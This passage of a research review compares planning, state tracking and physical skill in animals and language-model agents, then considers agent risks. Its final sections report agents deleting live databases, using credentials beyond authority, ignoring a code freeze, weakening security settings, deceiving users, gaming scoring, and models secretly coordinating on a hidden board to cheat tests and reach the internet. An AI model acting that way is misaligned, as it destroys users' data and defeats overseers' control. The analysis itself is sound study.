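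GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems and less than 5% of the disguised ones. In September 2024, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length in writing, in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, but about 24% of larger problems that needed at least 20 steps. This was a large improvement over GPT-4, but the model's success still depended partly on familiar words and short plans.

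*The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models on harder problems from a planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a well-known program built for planning. Disguising the problems still lowered the scores of all the language models, but less than in earlier studies. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 with more capable models. The block-stacking failures of 2022 and 2023 are therefore outdated and can't support a claim that language models are unable to plan.

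These problems make planning easier in one respect, because they specify the goal, the starting position and the effect of every action. Raby's jays had to learn from experience that a room would have no breakfast, and nobody told them to prepare for it.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested whether a language model can plan what it will write later, even though it produces one token at a time. The study examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku while it wrote rhyming couplets. One couplet began with a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and the model completed it with a line ending in "rabbit".

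The researchers looked for patterns of internal activity that corresponded to particular words. Patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they added a pattern for "green", it wrote a line ending in "green", although this didn't rhyme.

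This is direct evidence of planning by the definition used here. The model chose earlier words to suit a particular later word, and chose different ones when the researchers changed that word. Studies of apes and birds rarely provide this kind of evidence, because the experimenters can see only which tool an animal takes. The model may well have found "rabbit" by association with "grab it", but it still had to construct a line that led to that word.

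The plan covered only a line of verse, and the model's training text contained many rhymes. The experiment doesn't show that a model can retain a goal for weeks or would prepare for something without a prompt. For longer tasks, agents often write out their plans. These plans are useful, but the agent may have copied their general form from similar tasks in its training text.

### Porting a program and running a vending machine

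AI agents can now complete projects that seem to require a great deal of planning. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Claude ported about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

Work on this scale involves many decisions whose consequences appear later. If two parts of a program have to exchange data, for example, the way an agent writes the first part limits what it can do in the second. But unlike a new project, a port starts with a program that already shows how to divide up the work and what each part should do. Software can check much of the new code within minutes, so the agent can find and repair many mistakes that a better plan would have avoided. The engineer could also step in. The port is strong evidence that an agent with this support can complete a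 very large project, but it doesn't show how much of the success came from planning.

Vending-Bench, a simulated business that Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs introduced in 2025, provides less help. An agent runs a vending machine, starting with $500. It pays a small daily fee, finds suppliers, orders stock and sets prices. Each task is simple, but an order placed today affects what the agent can sell days later.

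Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the first tests, had an average final total of about $2,200 over five runs. A person who tried the task once ended with $844. But in its worst run, the model ended with less money than it started with. Some models acted as if a delivery had arrived before it had, then failed to recover from the mistake. One treated the business as having failed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI. These breakdowns had no clear connection with when the model's input filled up, so running out of room for its record can't easily explain them.

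Results on a harder, year-long version improved quickly. Claude Opus 4.5 ended with an average of about $5,000 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. The best agents at that time could run the business profitably for a simulated year but were far from running it well. Anthropic has since released much stronger models, so these scores don't show how large the gap is in December 2026.

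Low profits may have causes other than poor planning. An agent might prepare well for the next delivery but negotiate badly with suppliers, or never discover which products sell best. To measure planning separately, an experimenter could give the agent fixed prices and a reliable sales forecast, and see whether it orders the right stock in time.

### Planning, retrieving and correcting

Language models probably do all three. The rhyme experiment shows a model planning a short way ahead. The lower scores on disguised problems suggest that models also retrieve plans learned for familiar tasks. An agent that writes code, runs it and repairs the errors is correcting itself from feedback. All three can produce a finished program, so the program alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

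The crow experiment could be adapted to tell the three methods apart. In earlier sessions, an agent would learn to use several software tools with invented names, each suited to different jobs. It would then see which job was coming and work on something else for a while. Before starting the job, it would have to choose one tool and lose access to the others. An unfamiliar job would follow known rules but need a combination of steps that the agent had never seen. The table shows the expected results for an agent that relied on only one of the methods.

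| Test | Planning | Retrieving a known plan | Correcting from feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar job, tools can be changed later | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Familiar job, one final choice | Succeeds | Succeeds | Chooses at random |
| Unfamiliar job, tools can be changed later | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds after errors |
| Unfamiliar job, one final choice | Succeeds | Fails | Chooses at random |

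In some trials, the experimenter would cancel the job before the agent chose and also offer it something useful for a different job. The crow study lacked this control. An agent that still took the tool for the cancelled job would be responding to what it had seen earlier, not to what it would need.

Leading models would probably do well if the instructions stated which job was coming. The jays' task suggests a harder version. The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis has no exact equivalent for a system that doesn't get hungry, but an experimenter can test whether an agent prepares for a need that its current instructions don't mention. Suppose an agent works in two folders on alternate mornings and can never reach the internet from one of them. Its record shows this, but nobody points it out. One evening it has a connection, some spare time and room to save a few files. If it saves the files needed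 for the next morning's work in the offline folder, it may be planning, or it may be putting files where they have been scarce. To find out, the experimenter could announce that tomorrow the connection will work in that folder but not in the other, and see where the agent saves the files.

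## Language models acting in simulated and physical spaces

A language model can save a file with one written command, but the animals in these experiments had to move around and handle things. A model that can describe the right action may be unable to carry it out. *A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physics. One question asks whether to make an outdoor pillow by blowing into a trash bag and tying it with a rubber band, or by doing the same with a tin can. The model only has to choose an answer, while someone making the pillow has to find a bag, notice if it has a hole and tie it before the air escapes.

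Acting requires sight, aim and timing, so a model that understands a task can still fail at it. But acting also provides feedback that a written question doesn't, so an agent that turns too far can see its mistake and turn back. A model may therefore do better or worse when it acts than when it answers written questions.

### The Animal-AI environment

The common-sense proposal of 2020 relied on a simulated laboratory called Animal-AI, first released in 2019. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that takes the place of an animal in an enclosure. The arena is a fenced square 40 units wide, and the agent is a ball one unit across. Green and yellow balls stand for food. The agent earns points by touching either kind, and touching a green ball also ends the episode. If the agent touches a red ball or a red patch of floor, it loses points and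 the episode ends. Experimenters build tasks by adding walls, ramps, tunnels and blocks that the agent can push.

The score starts at zero and falls by 1/*t* at each time step, where *t* is the time limit. With a limit of 250 steps, an agent that takes 100 steps to reach a green ball worth 1 scores 1 − 100/250 = 0.6. The experimenter chooses the pass mark. If it is 0.5, an agent that takes 130 steps scores 0.48 and fails, even though it found the ball.

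The standard set of tests has 300 designs based on animal research, each in three variants. The resulting 900 tasks are divided into ten levels of 90, which generally get harder. Level 1 only requires the agent to reach food. Level 2 tests whether it can tell better rewards from worse ones, and level 3 puts fixed obstacles in the way. Level 8 covers object permanence and memory, and level 10 covers causal reasoning, including tool use. In one object-permanence test, the environment holds the agent still while a green ball drops behind a wall. An agent that represents the ball as still being there should go around the wall to get it.

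More than 60 entrants competed in 2019 to build agents for these tasks without seeing the tasks in advance. The best of those agents, which were trained by reinforcement learning in the same environment, later became a baseline for evaluating language models.

### Three models and 59 children

Mecattaf and colleagues connected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three multimodal models from 2024, to the arena. The models received a picture and wrote short scripts using three commands. "Go" moved the agent forwards or backwards, "Turn" rotated it, and "Think" let the model reason in writing. Each model tried 40 tasks three times each, with four tasks from each level. In an earlier study, 59 children aged six to ten had done the same 40 tasks.

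The models passed some tasks in levels 1 and 2 and occasionally succeeded in levels 5, 6 and 8, but they failed nearly everything else. They never did better than the ten best competition agents. The children did better than the models at every level, although many children also did badly on some of the harder ones.

The children had watched a two-minute video about the game, so Mecattaf and colleagues repeated the first three levels after showing the models a worked example with pictures. The example made little difference overall. GPT-4o improved on levels 2 and 3, while Gemini got worse on both.

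The experimenters name several other obstacles. A model received only one picture after each script, so an agent that turned 180° could swing past a ball and never see it. The children saw the arena continuously and could correct their steering at every step, while the models had to commit to a whole movement. Turns came in multiples of 6°, so even the best available turn could be 3° off. Over 30 units, that is an error of about 1.6 units, enough to miss a ball the size of the agent. The models often narrowly missed the reward and had to come back for it.

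Each correction used up another script, and the experimenters allowed at most 30 scripts per episode to save money. They also started each episode afresh, whereas the children could learn from one arena to the next.

Despite these problems, the results show that the models of 2024, connected in this way, were much worse than children at getting food in a simulated arena. They show little about object permanence or causal reasoning, because the models were already failing in level 3, where the difficulty was getting around obstacles, and a failure in level 8 could have the same cause. A control condition could keep the route to the ball the same but leave the ball in view. If a model reached the visible ball but not the hidden one, it probably failed because the ball was hidden.

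The sample was also small. A model that could pass half of the 90 tasks in a level would still have about a 6% chance of failing all four tasks chosen from it, and repeating the same four tasks three times doesn't reduce that chance much.

### What the language model controls

Newer models can operate robots, but their share of the work varies a lot. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu et al., 2026) describes a common three-layer design for humanoid robots. At the top, a multimodal model interprets the scene and the instructions. Below it, a vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into movement commands. At the bottom, a controller moves the joints and keeps the robot upright. Developers train the lower two layers specifically for robots.

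In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when some of these layers are missing. They gave models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI different kinds of control over several robots, mostly in simulation. The table shows some of the best results in July 2026.

| What the language model controls | What other software does | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| A humanoid's joints | Nothing | No model ever got it to stand up |
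| A four-legged robot's joints, through a program the model writes | Nothing | Balanced for nearly two seconds |
| Movements of a robot arm's hand | Converts them into joint movements | Completed 5.5% of kitchen tasks |
| A four-legged robot's speed and direction | Walks and keeps its balance | 54 out of 100 on navigation tasks |

The failures at the top of the table are weak evidence about the models' physical understanding. Controlling the joints in real time would take about 83 commands a second, but the models could produce only one every few seconds. So the experimenters paused the simulation between commands, though the models still had to work out numerical forces for up to 29 joints. Animals don't reason about their muscles one at a time, so a model with a ready-made walking controller is a fairer match for an animal than one without.

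Even with such a controller, Berman and colleagues found that models reliably failed tasks that required keeping track of position for long. One of the 11 navigation tasks resembles the desert ant's problem. Coloured markers lead the robot along a winding path and then vanish, and the model has to bring the robot back to the start from memory. A compass reading in degrees helped every model more consistently than any extra picture did. Path integration requires both direction and distance, and the compass supplied the direction.

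Something similar happened with the robot arm. Depth maps and object outlines barely helped. Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on a set of ten tasks rose from 6% to 32% when it could move a cursor over the image to check what was at a given point and how far away it was. Le Fil Robotique's *Robo-Harness K1* (2026) reports a comparable result. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in 77.8% of trials on a robot-arm benchmark with tools that measure depth and distance, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 61.1% with only camera images. Much of what looks like poor physical reasoning may therefore result from inadequate measurement.

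Preset movements don't always help, though. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a real two-armed robot. The model succeeded in 90% of trials on a hard object-selection test when it directed the movements itself from what it saw, but in only 25% of trials on an easier test when it had to choose among preset movements using text descriptions.

Berman and colleagues also let language models supervise a vision-language-action model for the arm, accepting or changing each movement it proposed. On familiar tasks, the specialised model did worse under every language model's supervision than it did alone. On three tasks outside its training, which the specialised model could never do alone, some of the language models improved the results, and Mythos Preview solved a substantial share.

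The same group also had models control a real four-legged robot, and one trial showed that a model can recognise an obstacle and still steer into it. Claude Opus 4.6 had a picture with a mark at its centre. It recognised a trash can, noted that it was to the left of the mark and concluded that the way was clear. The can was right in front of the robot, which caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres. No model steered the robot all the way around the office corridors.

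### A simulated humanoid in late 2026

Models have improved a great deal since July. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), published on 25 November, covers nine models controlling a simulated Unitree G1, the type of humanoid that no model could get to stand up in the earlier study. The ten tasks include playing a melody on a toy piano, carrying a box to a shelf and watering plants. Each model practised each task five times and could keep only the notes and programs it had written. It then did the task ten times, with a different room, lighting and layout each time.

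OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for GPT-6.2 Sol. Forty of Astra's successes came from four tasks it completed every time: playing the piano, using an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart, and walking to a goal without disturbing a package. Every other model also completed the walking task every time. Astra succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes on the other six tasks. The nine models together got five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none of them got any laundry into the washing machine.

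All nine models, weak and strong, walked perfectly, which suggests that ready-made software was handling the robot's balance. The interesting part of the test is whether the models could find things, position the hands and write programs that still worked in a new room. This is a modest test of transfer, because the models do the same kind of task in a different scene. The successes show that a general model can learn to do some physical jobs from very little practice. The failures are harder to interpret. Laundry changes shape when a hand touches it, so a model could fail because it can't predict how cloth will move, because it can't see the cloth well enough, or because the simulated fingers are hard to control.

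*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by the evaluation company Playground, combines several robot benchmarks into one index. The best system's relative ability rose more than ninefold in the three months to November, after rising 2.4-fold in the previous 12 months. General language models now take the first two places, ahead of every system designed only for robots, but most of the tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

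A slightly earlier simulated contest, described in 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, had a different winner on skilled handling. A specialised system called Paimon did better than Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and two other general models at jobs such as opening doors and pouring, though all four beat specialised systems at following instructions and understanding space. The contest did not include GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, the models behind Playground's recent jump.

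### A robot in a car factory

Google DeepMind instead trained a model for robots. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced it on 10 November as the company's most capable vision-language-action model. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot called Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. It succeeded 96% of the time.

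Two models shared the work, according to the Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026). Gemini Robotics ER kept track of the whole job, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. In *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, 宋 (2026) reports that the head of Apptronik, which makes the robot, credited a few weeks of further training with a marked improvement and said performance fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real production line.

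Google didn't disclose the number of trials, so the precision of the 96% figure is unknown. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 trials, its true success rate could be not much above 80%. If it succeeded in 960 of 1,000, the true rate would probably be within a point or two of 96%. The figure also isn't comparable with Astra's 61%, because the factory robot did one job after weeks of training for it, while Astra did ten jobs after five practice runs at each.

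The laboratory results reported in 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) give a better idea of the model's range. Its success rate was 93% at closing the lid of a toolbox, compared with 0% for an earlier model, 75% at taking a hanging mug down and putting it on a table (up from 29%), and 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan (up from 0%). The robot still failed about half the time at sweeping, an ordinary household job.

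### Does physical understanding require a body?

Many researchers think that people learn how objects behave by handling them, and that a system without a body can't learn the same thing from text. *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models* (2025) takes this view of language models, contrasting their success in advanced mathematics with their failure to keep track of tasks and recover from errors when they acted. The roboticist Rodney Brooks goes further in a remark quoted in the forum post *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?*: "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way."

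The classic animal evidence for this side is an experiment with kittens that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. The kittens lived in the dark except for sessions in pairs in a round enclosure. One kitten walked while a mechanism carried the other along the same path in a basket, so both saw much the same things. Later, the kittens that had walked reached out a paw as a surface approached and avoided an apparent drop, but the carried kittens did not. To develop these responses, the kittens needed to see the results of their own movements.

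But the carried kittens became normal after about two days of walking around freely in the light, so they may have lacked the link between sight and movement rather than knowledge of objects and surfaces. The newly hatched chicks described earlier had expectations about an object they had never touched, which is also evidence that animals don't need to handle objects to know about them.

Robots also provide evidence for the other side. Berman and colleagues report that a general chat model with no robotics training can sometimes walk a four-legged robot slowly through a maze or put a plate on a stove, using tools that it writes or downloads. Huh and colleagues connected GPT Astra to a humanoid with a library of ready-made skills, and the robot tidied a kitchen it had never seen or been trained for. Robots have also learned to insert a key and spread peanut butter from vision and human demonstrations.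 The designer of a set of household challenges says in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he had assumed both tasks would require a sense of force.

These results count against the claim that a system needs a body of its own to understand the physical world. They don't show that such understanding can develop without anyone's physical experience, since the demonstrations came from people who operated the robots by hand, hundreds of times for each task, and the models' training text also came from people.

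The pot task in RoboColiseum shows why the remaining disagreement is hard to settle. A model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly and failed to lift it. When the experimenters told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. 新智元 concludes that the models lack physical common sense. But the model has surely read about pot handles, so it may have had the knowledge and not used it. Its success after the hint doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because the hint gave away the answer. Asking the same model in words how to lift a pot would be more informative. A correct answer would show that the problem lay in connecting its knowledge to its hand movements, much as it may have for the kittens in the basket.

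A model without a body can still learn how an unfamiliar world works by acting in it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels in the instruction-free games described earlier. It worked out each game's rules by acting, wrote them down in its own shorthand and used them to plan. The gap that the benchmark showed in March has therefore closed. But the games are turn-based and take place on a grid, where every move does exactly what the rules specify, so they don't test whether a model can handle things that slip, bend or spill.

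In 2021, Georg Ostrovski and colleagues ran a version of the kitten experiment with small neural networks that learned to play Atari video games. One network played, and an identical one learned from the same experience without choosing any of the actions. The passive network usually did far worse. Its training data didn't include the results of acting on its own mistaken estimates, so it could not correct them. Like language models, these networks had no bodies, which suggests that the important factor is the chance to test one's own expectations.

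That would also fit the robot results. Language models do well at tasks where the difficult part is something people have written about, such as a melody, a sum or the order of steps in a job. They do worst with cloth and dishes, where success depends on small adjustments that people make without describing them. Five practice runs were apparently too few to learn those adjustments. The Atari design could show whether the models lack experience of acting. Two copies of a model would get the same recordings of a robot folding laundry, but only one would control the robot while they were made.

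## What the gaps imply for the risks of AI agents

Most AI agents work on computers, where a single command can delete a company's records. An agent sees only a few files and the results of its recent commands. It has to keep track of everything else, including other people's latest changes, as a player in a shell game keeps track of the hidden ball. Weak tracking, prediction and planning could make such an agent either more or less dangerous, and there are serious arguments for both.

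### Two arguments

The first argument is that gaps cause accidents:

1. An agent acts on things it can't currently see, such as the contents of a database or a file that a colleague changed an hour ago.
2. To act safely, it needs an accurate record of those things and a correct prediction of what its action will do to them.
3. Agents sometimes have a wrong record or make a wrong prediction.
4. Some of their actions are hard to undo.
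5. So gaps in state tracking and causal prediction will sometimes lead to serious harm.

The room-exploration tests support the third premise. After the experimenters turned an object, GPT-5.2 usually kept its old record of the object, even when it had looked again. An agent that treated a colleague's edits the same way would overwrite them.

The second argument is that gaps limit danger:

1. The worst things an agent could do deliberately, such as keeping copies of itself running where nobody can shut them down, would take a long project.
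2. A long project requires planning and keeping track of a changing situation.
3. Agents do both badly.
4. So an agent couldn't complete such a project even if it tried.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used reasoning of this kind in November 2025. It judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement on earlier models, both for automating AI research and for running copies of itself without permission. Part of the support for this was an estimate that the model would succeed only half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours 42 minutes. (OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post.)

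Both arguments can be true of the same agent. Deleting a database takes one command, so a gap in competence that would ruin a month-long scheme would not prevent the deletion and may even cause it.

### How errors add up

The second argument relies heavily on arithmetic. If an agent has probability *p* of getting each step right, and its errors are independent and never corrected, its chance of completing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. The number of steps it can complete with probability *q* is therefore ln *q* / ln *p*. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps, a 50% chance of completing 69, and an 80% chance of completing 22. It has a 99% chance of completing only one.

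If an agent's error rate stays constant, the ratio of the 80% length to the 50% length is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, whatever the value of *p*, so the ratio is a convenient test of whether the rate is constant. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that it is. The 50% length would then work like the half-life of a radioactive atom, and an agent that had completed the first hour of a task without failing would be as likely to fail in the second hour as it had been in the first.

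Learning to fix errors can help an agent as much as learning to make fewer of them. If the agent in the example noticed and fixed nine out of ten of its mistakes, only 0.1% of steps would go permanently wrong, and it would complete 100 steps about 90% of the time. It would do equally well if it made a tenth as many mistakes and fixed none.

### Task lengths for models and people

The main data on long tasks come from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it defines the length as the average time of their successful attempts. It then fits a curve for how an agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long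 the agent works, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) calculated the ratio from these data. The ratio was about 0.3 for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, as Ord's hypothesis predicts. It was about 0.2 for leading models from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview, and 0.04 for people.

| Pattern | Ratio of 80% length to 50% length | 80% length if the 50% length is 16 hours |
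|---|---|---|
| Constant error rate | 0.32 | 5.1 hours |
| Models from GPT-4 to Mythos | 0.2 | 3.2 hours |
| People | 0.04 | 38 minutes |

Mineault and colleagues interpret a lower ratio as an error rate that falls during a task. They think people achieve this largely through metacognition, which means monitoring their own work and changing course when it goes badly. To illustrate its absence, they describe an app for practising chess endings in which White can win in one move. Three leading models of late 2025 wrote hundreds of lines of working code for the app but filled it with impossible positions. They could have checked the positions with a chess library the program already used.

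The 50% length grew 240-fold between GPT-4 and Mythos, from four minutes to 16 hours, while the ratio hardly changed. On this interpretation, models have become much less likely to make an error at any given step but no better at recovering as a task goes on.

The last column of the table shows that the ratio does not measure reliability. If two agents have the same 50% length, the one with the lower ratio is less dependable on short tasks but more likely to succeed on very long ones. Someone who needs an agent to work four times out of five should look directly at its 80% length.

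METR's other figures mostly agree with the 0.2. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that 80% lengths were four to six times shorter than 50% lengths, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25. But on METR's original set of tasks, the curves for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 imply higher ratios of about 0.27 and 0.29, close to the value for a constant error rate.

The data are also weakest for the longest tasks. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable, and the estimate for Mythos is right at that limit. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of the recorded successes on tasks longer than eight hours illegitimate because the agent had exploited the scoring instead of doing the work. METR last added a model to its page in May 2026. As of October, Metavert had found no 80% figure for newer leading models, so the 0.2 may not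 apply to the strongest models of December.

### Hard tasks or accumulating slips?

A more basic objection is that the ratio can't show whether errors become rarer during a task. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like METR's can come from agents whose error rate never changes within a task, if some tasks are harder than others.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the rest, and its error rate is constant throughout each task. Overall, it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take about 40 minutes and 50% of the time on tasks that take about three hours. The ratio of these two lengths is 0.22, nearly the same as for recent models. The agent's successes on longer tasks come mostly from the kind it is good at, which makes its error rate seem to fall.

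METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that such differences matter a great deal. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run had been a coin toss, GPT-5 would have got the same result in all six on only about 3% of tasks. Many of its failures must therefore come from something it consistently can't or doesn't do on particular tasks.

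The same may be true of people. METR's human testers are specialists, so one may fail a short task that requires a skill they lack, then succeed at a long one in a more familiar area. That could produce a ratio of 0.04 even if people don't have an unusual ability to recover.

Zhao also tested directly whether a step is equally difficult in a short task and a long one. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, received a starting number and two lists, and had to calculate a chain of values, reasoning in writing. To get each value, it multiplied the previous one by a number from the first list and added a number from the second. When the chain had 24 steps, 697 of 800 runs got them all right. When the same chain continued to 48 steps, 573 of 800 got the first 24 right. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop when its chain grew from 48 steps to 96.

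Most of the drop for Qwen came from the longer lists in the instructions, although they added only 144 tokens. A tester therefore can't predict an agent's results on long tasks by compounding its error rate on short ones. But when Zhao gave the model the correct 24th value and presented the second half as a new task, its error rate returned to that of a short chain.

### Three deleted databases

Accounts of real incidents can show whether gaps of this kind cause harm. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026), by Alexey Grigorev, describes one from February 2026. Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to Amazon's cloud service. The agent worked through Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources and lists the ones it manages in a state file. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform had no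 record of the existing resources and began to create them all again. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

Meanwhile, he copied the old state file across and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live platform for his online courses. It then said it would have Terraform destroy the resources, since this would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting them another way. The command deleted the live database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and its automatic backups. Amazon restored the data a day later from a copy that Grigorev couldn't see.

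A missing competence explains this case well. The agent switched from the first state file to the second, then acted as if the first were still in use, like a player who watches two cups change places and still points to the old position. The command would have removed only duplicates if the first file had been in use, but it removed the live platform because the second was.

But Grigorev made the same mistake. He hadn't noticed the switch, and when he saw the announcement, he thought it looked logical and let the command run. The agent showed little sign of knowingly exceeding its authority, since it announced what it was about to do and had earlier advised him to keep the two projects separate. Someone could find out whether it had lost track of the files or had not considered them by recreating the situation with dummy data and asking the agent, just before the command, what the state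 file listed.

Grigorev blamed himself for letting an agent run destructive commands without review. Fortune (2026) notes that Claude Code can be set to ask permission first, but that some programmers save time by letting it do more without asking.

In the second case, an agent made a wrong prediction and exceeded its authority. In April 2026, Cursor, a coding tool running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to Gizmochina, the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. Instead of asking for help, it found another credential in a separate file and used it to delete a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

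The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in his post *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026) that he asked the agent for an explanation and it listed the safety rules it had broken. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the agent said it had assumed the wrong scope for the deletion and guessed instead of checking.

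The model could read the record of its commands and describe them accurately, so the forum reader who compared its confession to one from a deck of tarot cards went too far. But it couldn't reliably report why it had issued those commands. A model asked to explain a disaster is likely to apologize, whether or not it had considered the rules beforehand. Reasoning written before the deletion would be much better evidence of why it acted. Without it, deleting live data looks like a wrong prediction, while using a credential that nobody had provided for the job looks like a failure to respect a limit.

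In the third case, the limit was explicit. Fortune (2025) reports that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from the software company Replit during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any changes to live systems. The agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, and later admitted to running unauthorised commands. It may have lost track of the freeze during a long session, or it may have remembered the freeze and gone ahead anyway. The admission can't settle which, for the same reason that Crane's confession couldn't. If repeating the instruction just before the command prevented such deletions, forgetting would become the more likely explanation, though the reminder might also work by adding emphasis.

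### Agents that don't stop at an obstacle

Experiments can separate these explanations better than single incidents can. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simple jobs interrupted by harmless errors, such as a missing file, a nonexistent web page or denied permission. In 64.9% of 2,000 runs, the agent responded with unsafe behaviour that the graders, mostly language models, rated as medium or high in severity. Examples include searching unrelated private files, weakening security settings and contacting strangers. In half of these runs, the agent didn't tell the user.

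In one trial during set-up, an agent running GPT-5.2 searched a researcher's website for a text file that wasn't there. It then found the researcher's public code and read every text file in it. One file contained a safety benchmark with requests for help with a biological weapon. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the experimenters' account, and eventually the university's administration and campus security got involved.

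Jha and colleagues found that increasing the agents' written reasoning did not reduce the unsafe behaviour. More written reasoning helps in the shell game, so it should have helped here too if the agents had merely lost track of the situation. Jha and colleagues think developers have trained agents to complete tasks without teaching them enough about when to stop. This suggests a disposition to keep going more than a failure to track the situation, although judging when an obstacle is a reason to stop is also a competence.

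Training can change this behaviour quickly. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra may have learned to respect limits, or it may have recognised the test. It may also be better at working out what users intend, as OpenAI says it is. The result counts against the simple rule that more capable agents are more likely to overreach.

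Some agents knowingly act against instructions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent did something clearly against the user's intentions, mostly from METR's own tests and Anthropic's published reports on its models. In 25 of them, the agent combined overreach with some form of deception. To hide an action, an agent usually needs some representation of what the user would object to, so a failure to keep track of what the user wants can't easily explain these cases. But METR selected incidents that seemed deliberate, so the list can't show how common they are relative to honest mistakes.

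The first argument is therefore sound but incomplete. Gaps in competence cause some accidents, such as Grigorev's, but in several of the worst cases the agent also went past a limit it had the information to recognise. Better state tracking would have done little to prevent this. Denying the agents permission to delete live data would have prevented all three losses, whatever their cause.

### Ways around a gap

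The second argument depends on the gap persisting. Written reasoning can close it, as it does for GPT-6 Sol in the shell game, and so can tools. Terraform's state file, for example, keeps track of hundreds of cloud resources for an agent that can't remember them all. This works well unless someone loads the wrong file.

Further training can also require little hardware. Ye and colleagues needed only four graphics cards to teach an ordinary small model the five-swap game. The model's skill broke down on longer games, so such limited training may close a gap only for the cases it covers. That may still be enough for someone with a single project, and anyone can train a model whose weights are public.

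Notes can keep a project going across many sessions and agents. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a group of OpenAI's models began cooperating to cheat on tests of their cybersecurity skills. They set up a hidden message board, exchanged ideas on it throughout May and June, and eventually gained access to the internet. OpenAI's staff didn't notice for weeks. The board kept a record that the models could use, so no single model had to remember the whole effort.

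This is much stronger evidence against the second argument than a score on a planning test, because the agents kept up a forbidden project for weeks outside a simulation. It doesn't show how much they planned, since they may have tried many things and written down whatever worked. But this makes little difference to the second argument, because agents can also complete a project by correcting from feedback.

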